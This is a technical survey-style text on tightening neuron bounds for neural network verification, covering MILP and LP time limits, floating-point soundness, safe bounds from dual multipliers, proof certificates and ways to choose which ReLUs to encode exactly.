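A program that uses a later constraint has to contain all the layers up to that constraint, so even a neuron in the first layer may need a program as large as the network. Later constraints also make the order of the sweep less clear, because new bounds in layer 1 can improve those in layer 2, which can then improve those in layer 1. The verifier therefore needs a rule for how often to repeat the sweep. Bounds that rely on a case split hold only in that branch of the search tree. Marabou's forward-backward analysis uses later constraints during a search.

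### Leaving out the earliest layers

Without such constraints, a program can end at the neuron it bounds, but it still grows with the neuron's depth. Tjeng and colleagues describe two ways to make it smaller while keeping its bound valid. The first drops everything before a chosen set of earlier neurons and lets each of those neurons take any value within its bounds, independently of the others. The second keeps the earlier layers but relaxes some of the binary variables. Interval arithmetic is the extreme case of the first, since it keeps nothing before the previous layer's outputs, and the LP is the extreme case of the second, since it relaxes all the binary variables.

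*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) includes only a window (s, t) of the network in each program, where t is the layer whose neurons are being bounded and s is the layer where the program begins. The program contains the weighted sums of layers s + 1 to t and encodes every unstable ReLU between them exactly. It constrains the outputs of layer s only by their known bounds.

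The horizon length H is the largest number of layers of weighted sums in a window. The method starts with t = 2 and increases t by one layer at a time, with s = max(t − H, 0). For a network with four hidden layers and an output layer, H = 2 gives the windows (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4), and H = 3 gives (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 4). With H = 4, every window starts at the input. A program never contains more than H − 1 layers of ReLUs, however deep the network is.

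Zhao and colleagues tested the method on digit classifiers from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The networks had three, five or seven layers, counting the output layer, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. For each layer, they ran the programs for all 256 neurons in parallel on 512 processor threads, two per neuron. Gurobi had 30 seconds for each program, so a layer took at most a minute. Gurobi stopped earlier if the bound it had proven was enough to fix the ReLU.

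The experiment compared five sources of bounds: full-depth MILPs, rolling-horizon MILPs, interval propagation, CROWN, and α-CROWN, which improves CROWN's linear bounds by gradient steps. Gurobi then solved the whole query as a MILP with each set of bounds. The limit was 20 minutes per query, including the time to compute the bounds. The comparison covers 85 of the benchmark's 90 queries because the α-CROWN code returned errors on the other five.

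| Source of the bounds | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Distance from l to u (average) | Queries decided | Time for bounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 4 s | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 62 | 4 s | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 61 | 5 s | 346 s |
| MILP, full depth | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 121 s | 202 s |
| MILP, rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 90 s | 155 s |

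At short time budgets, the three fast methods decided more queries because they computed their bounds within seconds. At longer budgets, both MILP methods decided more than the fast methods, and the rolling horizon decided more queries in less time than the full-depth version. The rolling horizon also decided three queries that had been difficult for the leading complete verifiers of the time. One of these, query 48, took less than five minutes, although no complete verifier in the competition had solved it.

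The times depend heavily on the hardware. The fast methods ran on one graphics processor, while the MILP methods had 512 threads available. If all of them were busy, 90 seconds of MILP solving would amount to almost 13 hours on a single thread. On an ordinary workstation, the MILP methods would need much more time before they overtook the fast ones.

The rolling horizon's advantage over full depth is also weaker evidence for short windows than it seems. Zhao and colleagues set H to 2 for the three-layer networks, 3 for the five-layer networks and 5 for the seven-layer networks. Under their rule for s, the three-layer networks get the same programs as in the full-depth method. In the deeper networks, only the programs for the last hidden layer differ, and they leave out only the first layer.

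When solved to optimality, full-depth programs give bounds at least as tight as windowed ones that start from the same earlier bounds. The rolling horizon's slightly narrower bounds therefore probably come from the 30-second limit, because Gurobi can get further on a smaller program in that time. Full depth did better on another measure, the lower bound on the safety margin that Zhao and colleagues computed by relaxing the final MILP to an LP. A positive lower bound proves the property. The average was −0.64 with full-depth bounds and −25 with rolling-horizon bounds, compared with −578 for α-CROWN.

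Because full solves took so much computation, the experiments varied the horizon length H only on query 48, whose network has four hidden layers. With H = 2, which encodes one layer of ReLUs exactly, the method fixed no ReLUs in the third and fourth hidden layers. With H = 3, which encodes two layers exactly, it fixed almost as many as the full-depth method.

They also removed the time limit on the same query. Bounding the third and fourth layers then took more than four hours, so they gave each program 24 threads instead of two. The number of fixed ReLUs hardly changed, which suggests that the 30-second limit did little harm here.

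A window loses every dependency between the outputs of layer s. If the program kept the dropped layers as triangle relaxations instead, it would need no more binary variables, and its optimal bound would be at least as tight. It would have more continuous variables, but these are usually much easier for a solver to handle. Liao and colleagues do this with partial MILPs that go back to the input.

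### How much effort the early layers deserve

Bounds from the previous layers matter more when a program encodes only a few ReLUs exactly. If a program for layer 3 encoded all the earlier ReLUs exactly, looser bounds on layer 2 would slow it down but leave its optimum unchanged. In a partial MILP, looser bounds make the optimum worse because they enlarge the triangle relaxations of the remaining ReLUs. They also leave more ReLUs unstable, so the same small number of binary variables covers a smaller share of them.

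Liao and colleagues tested this on MNIST 5×100, a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. They computed bounds for layer 3 twice, once after bounding layer 2 by LP and once after bounding it by partial MILP. The average distance between l and u over the neurons of layer 3 was much smaller when the layer 2 bounds came from partial MILPs. They take this as support for solving many small partial MILPs, one pair for each neuron, rather than a few large ones for the outputs alone.

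The experiment covers one small network and one pair of layers, so it can't show how large the benefit is elsewhere. But layer 2 is also a good place to focus effort because its programs are the smallest of the sweep and every later layer uses its bounds, directly or through the layers between.

Liao and colleagues use fewer binary variables in the programs for deeper layers. For MNIST 5×100, they open at least 48 ReLUs in each program for layer 2, 21 for layer 3, 11 for layer 4 and 6 for layer 5. Programs for deeper layers are larger, so they chose these numbers by experiment to make each hidden layer take about the same time. At most 100 ReLUs come before layer 2, so opening 48 covers nearly half of them even if all are unstable, while the 6 opened for layer 5 come from as many as 400.

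The output layer is an exception to the decline, with at least 14 opened ReLUs per program. It has only ten neurons, and their bounds decide the query directly. For a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, Liao and colleagues opened 200 ReLUs for each neuron in the second layer, none for those in the third, and at least 45 for each output neuron.

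## What happens at the time limit, and can a solver's bound be trusted?

A network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons needs up to 1,000 programs, two for each neuron. Some might run for hours, so verifiers usually limit the time for each one. With a limit of one second, the whole sweep takes at most 1,000 seconds on one processor core. If the work is split evenly across eight cores, each layer's 200 programs finish within 25 seconds, and all five layers within 125. Skipping the first hidden layer reduces these totals to 800 seconds on one core and 100 on eight.

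Real runs can exceed these figures a little, because the figures leave out the time to build the programs. Gurobi may also not check a limit until well after passing it, according to the *Parameter Groups* page of its documentation. A delay of a tenth of a second on each of 1,000 programs would add 100 seconds.

### What an interrupted MILP leaves behind

When maximizing, a MILP solver tracks two numbers. The incumbent is the value of the best solution found so far, and the dual bound is a limit the solver has proved no solution can exceed. The solver gets this limit by solving an LP for each case when it branches on a binary variable. No unexplored solution can exceed the largest optimum among the open cases. The incumbent rises and the dual bound falls as the search continues, and the solver finishes when they meet.

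If the solver runs out of time, the verifier has to record the dual bound. Take neuron b from the earlier example, whose true maximum is −0.5. A solver would finish such a small program at once, but suppose it stopped early with a dual bound of 0.2 and an incumbent of −1.5, which the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 produces. The incumbent is below the true maximum, so it isn't a valid upper bound. The verifier must record 0.2, and b's ReLU stays unstable.

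For b, the false bound would still lead to the correct conclusion that the ReLU is inactive. But the solver could stop with the same incumbent, −1.5, on a neuron whose true maximum is 0.3. Recording −1.5 as the upper bound would then fix an unstable ReLU at zero, and the verifier could miss a counterexample. When the solver minimizes, the dual bound approaches the true minimum from below and is again the number to record.

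An interrupted MILP rarely gives a looser bound than an LP, because once the solver has finished its first LP, with all binary variables relaxed, its dual bound is at least as tight as the triangle relaxation's. Badilla and colleagues keep the best dual bound whenever Gurobi fails to reach the optimum. In the rare cases where there is none, they use a crude bound that is a single number for the whole layer. A verifier that has already run CROWN has a better fallback, and it should always keep the tighter of the old and new bounds.

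The gap between the incumbent and the dual bound limits how much the recorded bound could improve with more time. With an incumbent of −1.5 and a dual bound of 0.2, the upper bound can fall by at most 1.7. Finding better incumbents takes time and does not directly tighten the recorded bound. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, the solver aims to spend 5% of its running time on heuristics that look for solutions, and a larger share slows progress on the dual bound. A verifier can supply a solution itself by running the network on any allowed input, so it has reason to lower this share.

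A full MILP may still have a loose dual bound at the time limit, so a partial MILP that finishes can give a tighter one.

### What an interrupted LP leaves behind

LPs usually finish within the limit, but in a large network some may not. Whether an unfinished LP gives a usable bound depends on the algorithm.

The primal simplex method moves between corners of the region allowed by the constraints, never making the objective worse. If it stops early, its current value is the objective at one allowed point, so the maximum may be higher. In the LP for b, the corner x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0 gives b = −2.5. If the method stopped there, −2.5 would not be an upper bound, because b reaches −0.5 in the network itself.

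The dual simplex method approaches the maximum from above. It assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and the weighted sum of the constraints limits the objective. For example, combining r₁ ≤ 2 with the triangle's upper edge r₂ ≤ 1 + a₂/2 gives

b ≤ 4 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 4.5 ≤ 1.5.

Replacing r₁ ≤ 2 with the other triangle's upper edge lowers the limit from 1.5 to 0.5, the LP's optimum. Both limits are valid, so the verifier could use 1.5 if time ran out before the method found 0.5. The method needs suitable multipliers to start, which are easy to find here because every variable has finite bounds.

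Gurobi can also run several LP algorithms at once and use the result of whichever finishes first. A verifier that puts a short time limit on its LPs should therefore choose the dual simplex method explicitly, or compute a bound from whatever multipliers the solver has, using a formula given below.

### Stopping at zero

A solver can often stop before it reaches the optimum or the time limit. If the verifier only needs to know whether a ReLU is inactive, the sign of the neuron's maximum is enough. A negative dual bound proves the ReLU is inactive. A positive incumbent in a full MILP comes from an input that activates the ReLU, so no method can prove it inactive.

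Gurobi's BestBdStop parameter ends the run once the dual bound is at least as good as a given value, and BestObjStop does the same for the incumbent. Both return the same status code, so the verifier has to check the dual bound and the incumbent to see which condition ended the run. When the program minimizes the neuron instead of maximizing it, the signs are reversed, so a positive dual bound proves the ReLU active and a negative incumbent rules that out.

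Both parameters work only for MILPs. A third parameter, Cutoff, lets the user specify that solutions worse than a given value are of no interest, and its description does not restrict it to MILPs. With a cutoff of zero, a maximization whose optimum is negative ends with a special status, which proves that the ReLU is inactive but gives no numerical bound. If the optimum is zero or more, the solver continues until it finds that optimum.

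Gurobi advises adding a small tolerance to BestBdStop and BestObjStop, because rounding might otherwise prevent the solver from stopping when it should. For BestBdStop, this advice conflicts with soundness. A value of +10⁻⁶ would make the solver stop more reliably, but a dual bound of +10⁻⁶ does not prove a ReLU inactive. A value slightly below zero is safer, though the solver may take longer on neurons whose maximum is almost exactly zero.

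Stopping at a positive incumbent has two drawbacks. First, the network may not be able to produce the incumbent of a partial MILP, so the incumbent shows only that this program cannot prove the ReLU inactive. The verifier can check whether it can by running the network on the incumbent's input. Second, the value of u matters even when the ReLU remains unstable. Suppose l is −3, the true maximum is 0.1, and the dual bound is still 1 when the solver finds a positive incumbent. If the verifier stops there, the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to 0.75 when the true output is zero. With the exact maximum, it would allow about 0.10.

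It makes sense to stop any program early once its dual bound is negative, but to stop on a positive incumbent only if the remaining time is better spent on other neurons. Neither rule saves much time when the true maximum is close to zero, because the solver must then almost finish before it can determine the sign.

A verifier can skip some of these programs. If a neuron is positive on one allowed input and negative on another, its ReLU is unstable, and tighter bounds cannot prove it always active or always inactive. Running the network on a few inputs finds many such neurons with little computation. Marabou has a component that evaluates concrete inputs this way, and Wu and colleagues report that it supports an optimization of LP tightening first used in NNV, another verifier.

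### A limit per program or a total budget

Published time limits vary widely. Badilla and colleagues gave Gurobi one hour for each bound, 120 times the 30 seconds that Zhao and colleagues allowed in their rolling-horizon experiment. For a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, one hour per bound allows up to 2,000 hours of solving. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Badilla and colleagues wanted to compare the tightest bounds with bounds that are faster to compute, across 96 networks that classify digits, and they did not deduct the tightening time from the time for verification.

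The 1,200-second limit that Tjeng and colleagues set applied to the final MILP for each image, not to neuron bounds. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes the presolve step of MIPVerify, the tool that Tjeng and colleagues released, as continuing from LPs to full MILPs that stop early.

A limit per program is simple and prevents one hard neuron from holding up a layer for long. But it limits the total time only loosely, because the worst case grows with the number of neurons. It also doesn't let hard programs use the time that easy ones leave over. Suppose a sweep has 800 programs, of which 600 finish in 0.05 seconds each and 200 are hard. With a limit of one second per program, the easy programs take 30 seconds and the hard ones 200, or 230 in total. A total budget of 800 seconds, which is the worst case under that limit, would leave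 3.85 seconds for each hard program.

Under a total time budget, running each program to the end may use up all the time on the early layers, because there is no way to know in advance which programs are hard. A simple compromise is to divide the remaining time by the number of remaining programs and use the result as the next program's limit, so that time saved on easy neurons goes to later ones. If the budget runs out, the remaining neurons keep their bounds from a faster method, which are weaker but still valid.

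Any limit in seconds also makes results harder to reproduce. On a faster or less busy machine, the solver reaches a tighter dual bound for the same program. That bound may fix a ReLU that would stay unstable on another machine, which changes the later search. Gurobi can instead limit the number of branching nodes it explores. Results then depend much less on machine speed, but the running time is harder to predict.

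### Tolerances and bounds close to zero

A dual bound computed in exact arithmetic is a proof, but Gurobi uses double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits, and accepts small errors by design. By default, a solution may violate each constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. Users can set this tolerance from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², but tightening it can make difficult programs much slower. According to Gurobi's documentation, merging constraints to simplify a program before solving can occasionally accumulate numerical errors.

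The constraint tolerance affects the incumbent more than the dual bound. Suppose 100 inactive ReLUs each output 10⁻⁶ instead of zero, and the next neuron adds them with weight 1. Its value is then 10⁻⁴ too high, so the neuron may never be positive even if the incumbent is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The same error can only raise the maximum, so an upper bound becomes looser but stays valid.

Rounding errors in the solver can make the dual bound invalid by putting it below the true maximum. The solver may use slightly wrong multipliers in an LP, or discard a case as impossible when it contains a solution.

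Small errors matter most near zero, where they can change a bound's sign. If the solver reports an upper bound of −10⁻⁹ but the true maximum is 10⁻⁸, the verifier would wrongly fix the ReLU as inactive. To avoid this, the verifier can loosen each bound by a margin, for example 10⁻⁵, and treat the ReLU as unstable if its upper bound becomes positive. This loosens the relaxation only slightly, since with an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ the triangle adds an error of at most 10⁻⁵, but the verifier may have to split on one more ReLU.

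A margin protects against ordinary rounding errors but doesn't prove that the bound is valid. *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima* notes that LP solvers sometimes fail to find a good approximation to the optimum without warning.

### Attacks on floating-point verifiers

Zombori and colleagues showed how large the error can become by building a network around the sum ω − ω + 1, which equals 1. If ω is 2⁵⁴, ω + 1 rounds to ω in double precision, so a program that adds 1 to ω before subtracting ω gets 0. The network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. Users of commercial solvers have little control over the order in which the solver adds numbers.

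In their network, one neuron's largest possible value is this sum, and the classification depends on it. If a verifier computed an upper bound of zero for that neuron, it would fix the ReLU as inactive and remove it from every later program. The researchers ran MIPVerify on 8,500 parameter combinations, and in every case some allowed input changes the classification. MIPVerify reported each time that no such input exists, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK.

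Ordinary training doesn't produce weights of 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion), so an inspector would notice them. Zombori and colleagues therefore replaced each large weight with a product of smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. For ω = 2⁵⁴, these smaller weights average about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. Between 92% and 99% of these networks, depending on the range of the other parameter, still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers. For larger ω, all of them did.

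They also used the construction to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A bright pixel in the top left corner triggers the backdoor. Making very small random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect other attacks are possible. Anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier has to take this possibility seriously.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked networks that they had trained normally for robustness. They started with an image that MIPVerify had verified as robust and dimmed it until MIPVerify could only just verify it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed image closest to a misclassification, and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the network misclassified any of the resulting images, MIPVerify's result was wrong for the network as it actually ran.

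They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of running the network in PyTorch, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate varied greatly with the convolution algorithm. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they succeeded in 25 of 32 cases with the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but less accurate, and in 6 of 32 with another algorithm on the same GPU.

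Jia and Rinard searched for images at the very edge of what MIPVerify could verify, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of its ordinary results are wrong. The same experiment suggests why looser methods are less exposed to such errors. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed versions, because its bounds were too loose to verify such close cases. This protection fails if the attacker can choose the weights, as Jia and Rinard showed by building a network that fooled CROWN.

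They reject the simple remedy of verifying a slightly larger set of inputs than necessary. Verifying a perturbation of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 would cover most rounding errors in practice, but it guarantees nothing because an attacker can scale a network's outputs to enlarge the effect of rounding.

Even a perfect solver would leave part of the problem. A verifier that models exact arithmetic proves a property of the mathematical network, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and the order of its additions can vary between machines or runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that no leading verifier they know of guarantees the behaviour of a deployed network, not even those that account for rounding in their own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with the network as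 it runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### A safe bound from approximate multipliers

A verifier can correct for the LP solver's rounding errors with little extra computation. Neumaier and Shcherbina described the method in 2004, in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*. It uses the multipliers that the solver returns to compute a bound that holds however inaccurate those multipliers are.

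Write the LP for a neuron's upper bound as

maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and l ≤ x ≤ u,

where x now contains all the variables of the program, b is the vector of right-hand sides, and l and u are the variables' bounds. Let y be any vector of multipliers, none of them negative, and let d = c − Aᵀy be the part of the objective that the weighted constraints leave over. Then

cᵀx = yᵀAx + dᵀx ≤ yᵀb + Σⱼ max(dⱼlⱼ, dⱼuⱼ).

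The inequality holds because Ax is at most b and each term dⱼxⱼ is largest at one end of xⱼ's range. This doesn't require y to be optimal. The right-hand side equals the LP's maximum when the multipliers in y are optimal, and is slightly larger when they are slightly wrong.

In the LP for neuron b, the constraints that matter are the upper edges of the two triangles, r₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1 and r₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1. The optimal multipliers are 2 and 1. Suppose the solver returns 1.99 and 1.01, a much larger error than a real solver would normally make. The formula then gives these contributions:

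| Term | Left over (dⱼ) | Range of the variable | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted constraints, yᵀb | – | – | 3.00 |
| r₁ | 0.01 | 0 to 2 | 0.02 |
| r₂ | −0.01 | 0 to 2 | 0.00 |
| x₁ | 1.50 | −1 to 1 | 1.50 |
| x₂ | 0.49 | −1 to 1 | 0.49 |

The sum is 5.01. Subtracting the constant 4.5 gives an upper bound of 0.51, slightly above the LP's true maximum of 0.5. Ignoring the small amounts left over for r₁ and r₂ would give 0.49, which is too low to be a valid upper bound.

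The computer must also round this last calculation in the safe direction, upwards for an upper bound. Interval arithmetic does this automatically if it rounds each interval's ends outwards. The extra work is about one multiplication by the constraint matrix, far less than solving the LP. The method needs reliable finite bounds for every variable, which interval propagation can provide in a neural network. The formula also works for an LP that ran out of time, because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound.

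Signs are easy to get wrong in such formulas. Guilbeau and colleagues found two sign errors in Neumaier and Shcherbina's printed formulas, and listed more than 30 works that had cited the paper without reporting the errors. In one test with a true minimum of −18,000, the misprinted formula gave a "safe" lower bound of about −3,023, which is invalid because it is above the minimum. The corrected formula gave about −18,963.

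For a MILP, the solver would have to apply such a correction in every case it closes. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Steffy and Wolter, describes another correction, which adjusts approximate multipliers until they satisfy their conditions exactly. The paper reports that this is faster than solving a sequence of LPs exactly.

Jia and Rinard found no neural network verifier that used an exact or conservative MILP solver. They expected exact solving to be too slow, and noted that the verifier would also have to compute the encoding's neuron bounds exactly. They considered a conservative solver more practical, but its results would still hold only for networks that run with the kind of arithmetic the verifier assumes.

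### Bounds that come with a proof

The multipliers of an LP also serve as a certificate that another program can check without solving the LP again. This works because, by the Farkas lemma, a system of linear constraints has no solution exactly when some weighted combination of them gives a contradiction. To certify that a neuron never exceeds u, the LP solver supplies multipliers for which the formula above gives at most u. The checker needs only additions and multiplications, which it can do with exact fractions.

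A MILP bound needs a certificate for every case the solver closed. Neuron b with only r₂ opened has two cases. If the second ReLU is inactive, r₂ is 0 and the upper edge for r₁ gives b ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 2.5. If it is active, r₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the same edge gives b ≤ 2x₁ − 2.5. Both expressions are at most −0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, so the two cases together prove that b ≤ −0.5.

With K opened ReLUs, a complete certificate would have to cover up to 2ᴷ cases and justify each cutting plane and each simplification the solver made before branching. Gurobi returns the final bound without this record, and as Zombori and colleagues note, many techniques inside commercial solvers are proprietary. Anyone who wants to check a Gurobi MILP bound has to prove it again by other means.

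Marabou can record proofs of its search. According to Wu and colleagues, an UNSAT proof is a tree whose nodes are the states of the search. Each leaf contains a vector of multipliers that shows that the leaf's constraints are contradictory. Nodes can also contain lemmas, which are bounds that Marabou derived from a ReLU during the search, and each lemma needs its own vector. A checker then verifies every lemma and leaf in the tree.

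In 2024 this proof mode supported only some of Marabou's features and did not support parallel solving. Each lemma must have its own vector, which is a particular obstacle for MILP tightening. The proof could in principle include an LP bound with its multipliers, but a bound from a Gurobi MILP comes with nothing the checker could verify.

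## Which ReLUs should be encoded exactly in a partial MILP?

A partial MILP exactly encodes a chosen set X of the unstable ReLUs before its target neuron and relaxes the rest. It becomes the LP when X is empty and the full MILP when X contains every unstable ReLU. The verifier can choose a different X for each target, and even for the upper and lower bounds of the same target.

A verifier cannot find the best set of ReLUs to encode exactly by trying every set. If 116 unstable ReLUs come before the target neuron and the verifier encodes 21 of them exactly, there are more than 10²² possible sets. So it needs a rule that estimates how much each ReLU matters and takes far less time than solving the MILP.

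### How the running time grows with the number of opened ReLUs

Let K be the number of ReLUs in X. Computing one bound takes at most 2ᴷ LPs, so computing a lower and an upper bound for each of N neurons takes up to 2N·2ᴷ. This limit grows exponentially with K but linearly with N. With 500 neurons and K = 20, it is about a billion LPs. A search tree over 500 unstable ReLUs could have 2⁵⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Actual runs stay far below both limits, so finding out which approach is faster requires experiments.

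The algorithm of Liao and colleagues adds one step to the usual sweep from input to output. Before Gurobi minimizes and maximizes a neuron's value, the verifier selects the K earlier ReLUs that matter most for that neuron and encodes them exactly. Each MILP also includes the recorded bounds of all earlier neurons as constraints.

They measured the effect of K on layer 3 of MNIST 5×100 for a single image, choosing ReLUs from layers 1 and 2 with their own scoring rule:

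| Opened ReLUs | Time | Average distance from l to u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LP) | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 24 | 70.8 s | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Going from 10 to 20 opened ReLUs multiplies the worst-case number of combinations by 1,024, but the time less than doubled. Liao and colleagues attribute this to Gurobi's heuristics, which avoid most of the combinations when few ReLUs are opened. The heuristics become less effective above about 25 opened ReLUs. Opening the 25th ReLU doubled the time to 140 seconds and narrowed the average range by only 0.016. With 24 opened ReLUs, the partial MILPs took about 2% of the full MILP's time and achieved 79% of its improvement over the LP.

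### Exact encoding in the early layers only

The simplest rule depends only on the target neuron's layer. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, a verifier that follows this rule. For the paper's fully connected digit classifiers, RefineZono bounds neurons in layers 2 to 4 with MILPs that encode all earlier ReLUs exactly, and neurons in deeper layers with LPs. The set X of exactly encoded ReLUs therefore contains either every unstable ReLU before the target or none of them.

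Early layers are a good place to encode ReLUs exactly. But a neuron in layer 4 of a network with 200 neurons per layer can have 600 unstable ReLUs before it, and Gurobi has at most one second to compute each of the neuron's bounds. A neuron in layer 5 gets no binary variables, even if a few would tighten its bounds considerably.

RefineZono also ranks neurons, but it uses the ranking to decide how much time to spend tightening each neuron's bounds, not which ReLUs to encode exactly in that neuron's program. It ranks the neurons of a layer by the width of their bounds and again by the sum of their absolute outgoing weights, then adds the two ranks. The neurons with the smallest combined ranks get up to one second per program, and the remaining candidates get half the average time that the first group took.

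Singh and colleagues reversed RefineZono's ranking on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, so that the neurons with the largest sums got the most time. The running time hardly changed, and RefineZono verified two fewer images. With the normal ranking, it verified 38% of the images in about 14 minutes each. DeepPoly, the symbolic method they compared it with, verified 30% in about a second each.

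### Weight times width

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) encodes only some of the neurons in each layer more precisely. It divides a neuron's input range into segments, encloses the activation function in a small polygon on each segment, and uses binary variables to select the segment. The method also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but a ReLU needs only two segments, meeting at zero, to be encoded exactly.

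For fully connected layers, one method ranks each neuron by the width of its range, divided by its current number of segments and multiplied by its weight in the next layer. It then adds a segment to each neuron in the top p percent (p = 20 in the experiments), and can repeat this pass several times. Each program includes only the last few layers before its target neuron.

Liao and colleagues use a simpler version as their baseline. It opens only ReLUs in the layer just before the target. If wⱼ is the weight from ReLU j to the target, the score is

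|wⱼ|·(uⱼ − lⱼ).

A wide range makes a large triangle, and a large weight passes more of the triangle's error on to the target. The score takes almost no computation, but it can be badly wrong in two ways.

It ignores the sign of the weight, so the highest score can go to a ReLU with a negative weight, which cannot improve the upper bound.

Width is also a poor measure of the triangle's error. A ReLU with bounds −0.1 and 10 has a width of 10.1, but the triangle exceeds the true output by at most 0.1. With bounds −2 and 2, the width is 4 and the largest error is 1.

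### Scores adapted from branching rules

A branch-and-bound verifier makes a similar choice whenever it splits a query. Ideally, it would try every possible split, bound both halves and keep the best, which is called full strong branching. This takes too long with thousands of unstable ReLUs, so verifiers estimate which split is best.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) introduced one such estimate, BaB-SR, which scores each unstable ReLU by roughly estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel et al., 2021) modified the score and added a trial step, calling the result Filtered Smart Branching (FSB). FSB picks up to two candidates per layer by score, computes quick bounds for both halves of each candidate's split, and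 chooses the candidate whose worse half has the best bound. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as a special case of lookahead, in which a verifier simulates splits before committing to one.

Liao and colleagues keep the scores and drop the trial step, which does not suit a partial MILP. They call the results global scores. The calculation starts at the target and works backwards. Each ReLU gets a number λ that estimates how much the target rises when the ReLU's output rises by 1. For a ReLU j in the layer just before the target, λⱼ is its weight wⱼ. For a ReLU i one layer earlier, with weight vᵢⱼ to neuron j,

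λᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ·ρⱼ·λⱼ, where ρⱼ = uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ).

The factor ρⱼ is the slope of the triangle's upper edge. For a fixed ReLU it is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The same formula continues back to the first layer. If β is the neuron's bias, its BaB-SR score is

|ρ·l·max(λ, 0) + max(0, λβ) − ρλβ|.

The FSB score has min(0, λβ) in place of max(0, λβ), a change that De Palma and colleagues made to favour splits that improve the bound in both halves. If the bias is zero, the two scores are equal and reduce to

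−lu/(u − l)·max(λ, 0).

This score is the triangle's largest error multiplied by its estimated effect on the target, so it avoids both faults of scoring by weight times width. One backward pass scores every ReLU in the network for a given target, including those many layers back.

The score is weak because it assumes the largest error for every triangle and the average slope ρ for every ReLU on the way to the target. Suppose ReLU i feeds neuron j with weight v, neuron j's ReLU feeds the target with weight w, both neurons have bounds −1 and 1, and neither has a bias. Then ρ is 1/2, and the score of ReLU i is vw/4 if the weights have the same sign and 0 otherwise.

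If one weight is positive and the other negative, the score of 0 is correct, because the solver already pushes the output of ReLU i down to its true value. If both weights are 1, the score is 1/4, and the true gain lies between 0 and 1/4. The gain is 0 when the solver's optimum has ReLU i's input at −1 or 1, where the triangle has no error.

If both weights are −1, the score is again 1/4, but it can be too low as well as too high. The solver now minimizes the output of neuron j's ReLU, so the triangle's lower edges matter, and their slopes are 0 and 1, not 1/2. If neuron j is well below zero at the optimum, correcting ReLU i changes nothing. If neuron j is positive, the full correction reaches the target, and the gain can be 1/2, twice the score.

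No formula that uses only weights and bounds can distinguish these cases. They depend on the values that the neurons take at the optimum.

### Scoring with an LP solution

Solution-aware scoring (SAS), which Liao and colleagues propose, gets these values from one LP that maximizes the target with every ReLU relaxed. This LP has no binary variables, so it usually takes much less time than the partial MILP that follows. Its solution gives each earlier neuron j a pre-activation value z̄ⱼ and an output r̄ⱼ. Under the triangle relaxation, r̄ⱼ can be larger than the true output max(0, z̄ⱼ).

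For a ReLU in the layer just before the target, the score is this difference multiplied by the weight:

SASⱼ = wⱼ·(r̄ⱼ − max(0, z̄ⱼ)).

If wⱼ is negative, the LP has already set r̄ⱼ to its true value, so the score is 0. The formula omits the bias because the LP solution accounts for it.

For a ReLU i two layers before the target, the verifier works out how the correction would spread. The output of ReLU i would change by δ = max(0, z̄ᵢ) − r̄ᵢ, which is zero or negative, and each neuron j in the next layer would change by Δzⱼ = vᵢⱼ·δ. The change Δrⱼ in that neuron's output depends on its weight and its value in the LP solution:

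- If wⱼ is positive, the LP has put the output on the triangle's upper edge, and Δrⱼ = ρⱼ·Δzⱼ.
- If wⱼ is negative and z̄ⱼ is at least 0, the output equals z̄ⱼ. It changes by the full Δzⱼ unless that would make it negative, so Δrⱼ = max(Δzⱼ, −z̄ⱼ).
- If wⱼ is negative and z̄ⱼ is below 0, the output is 0 and rises only if the neuron becomes positive, so Δrⱼ = max(0, z̄ⱼ + Δzⱼ).

The score is the resulting fall in the target:

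SASᵢ = −Σⱼ wⱼ·Δrⱼ.

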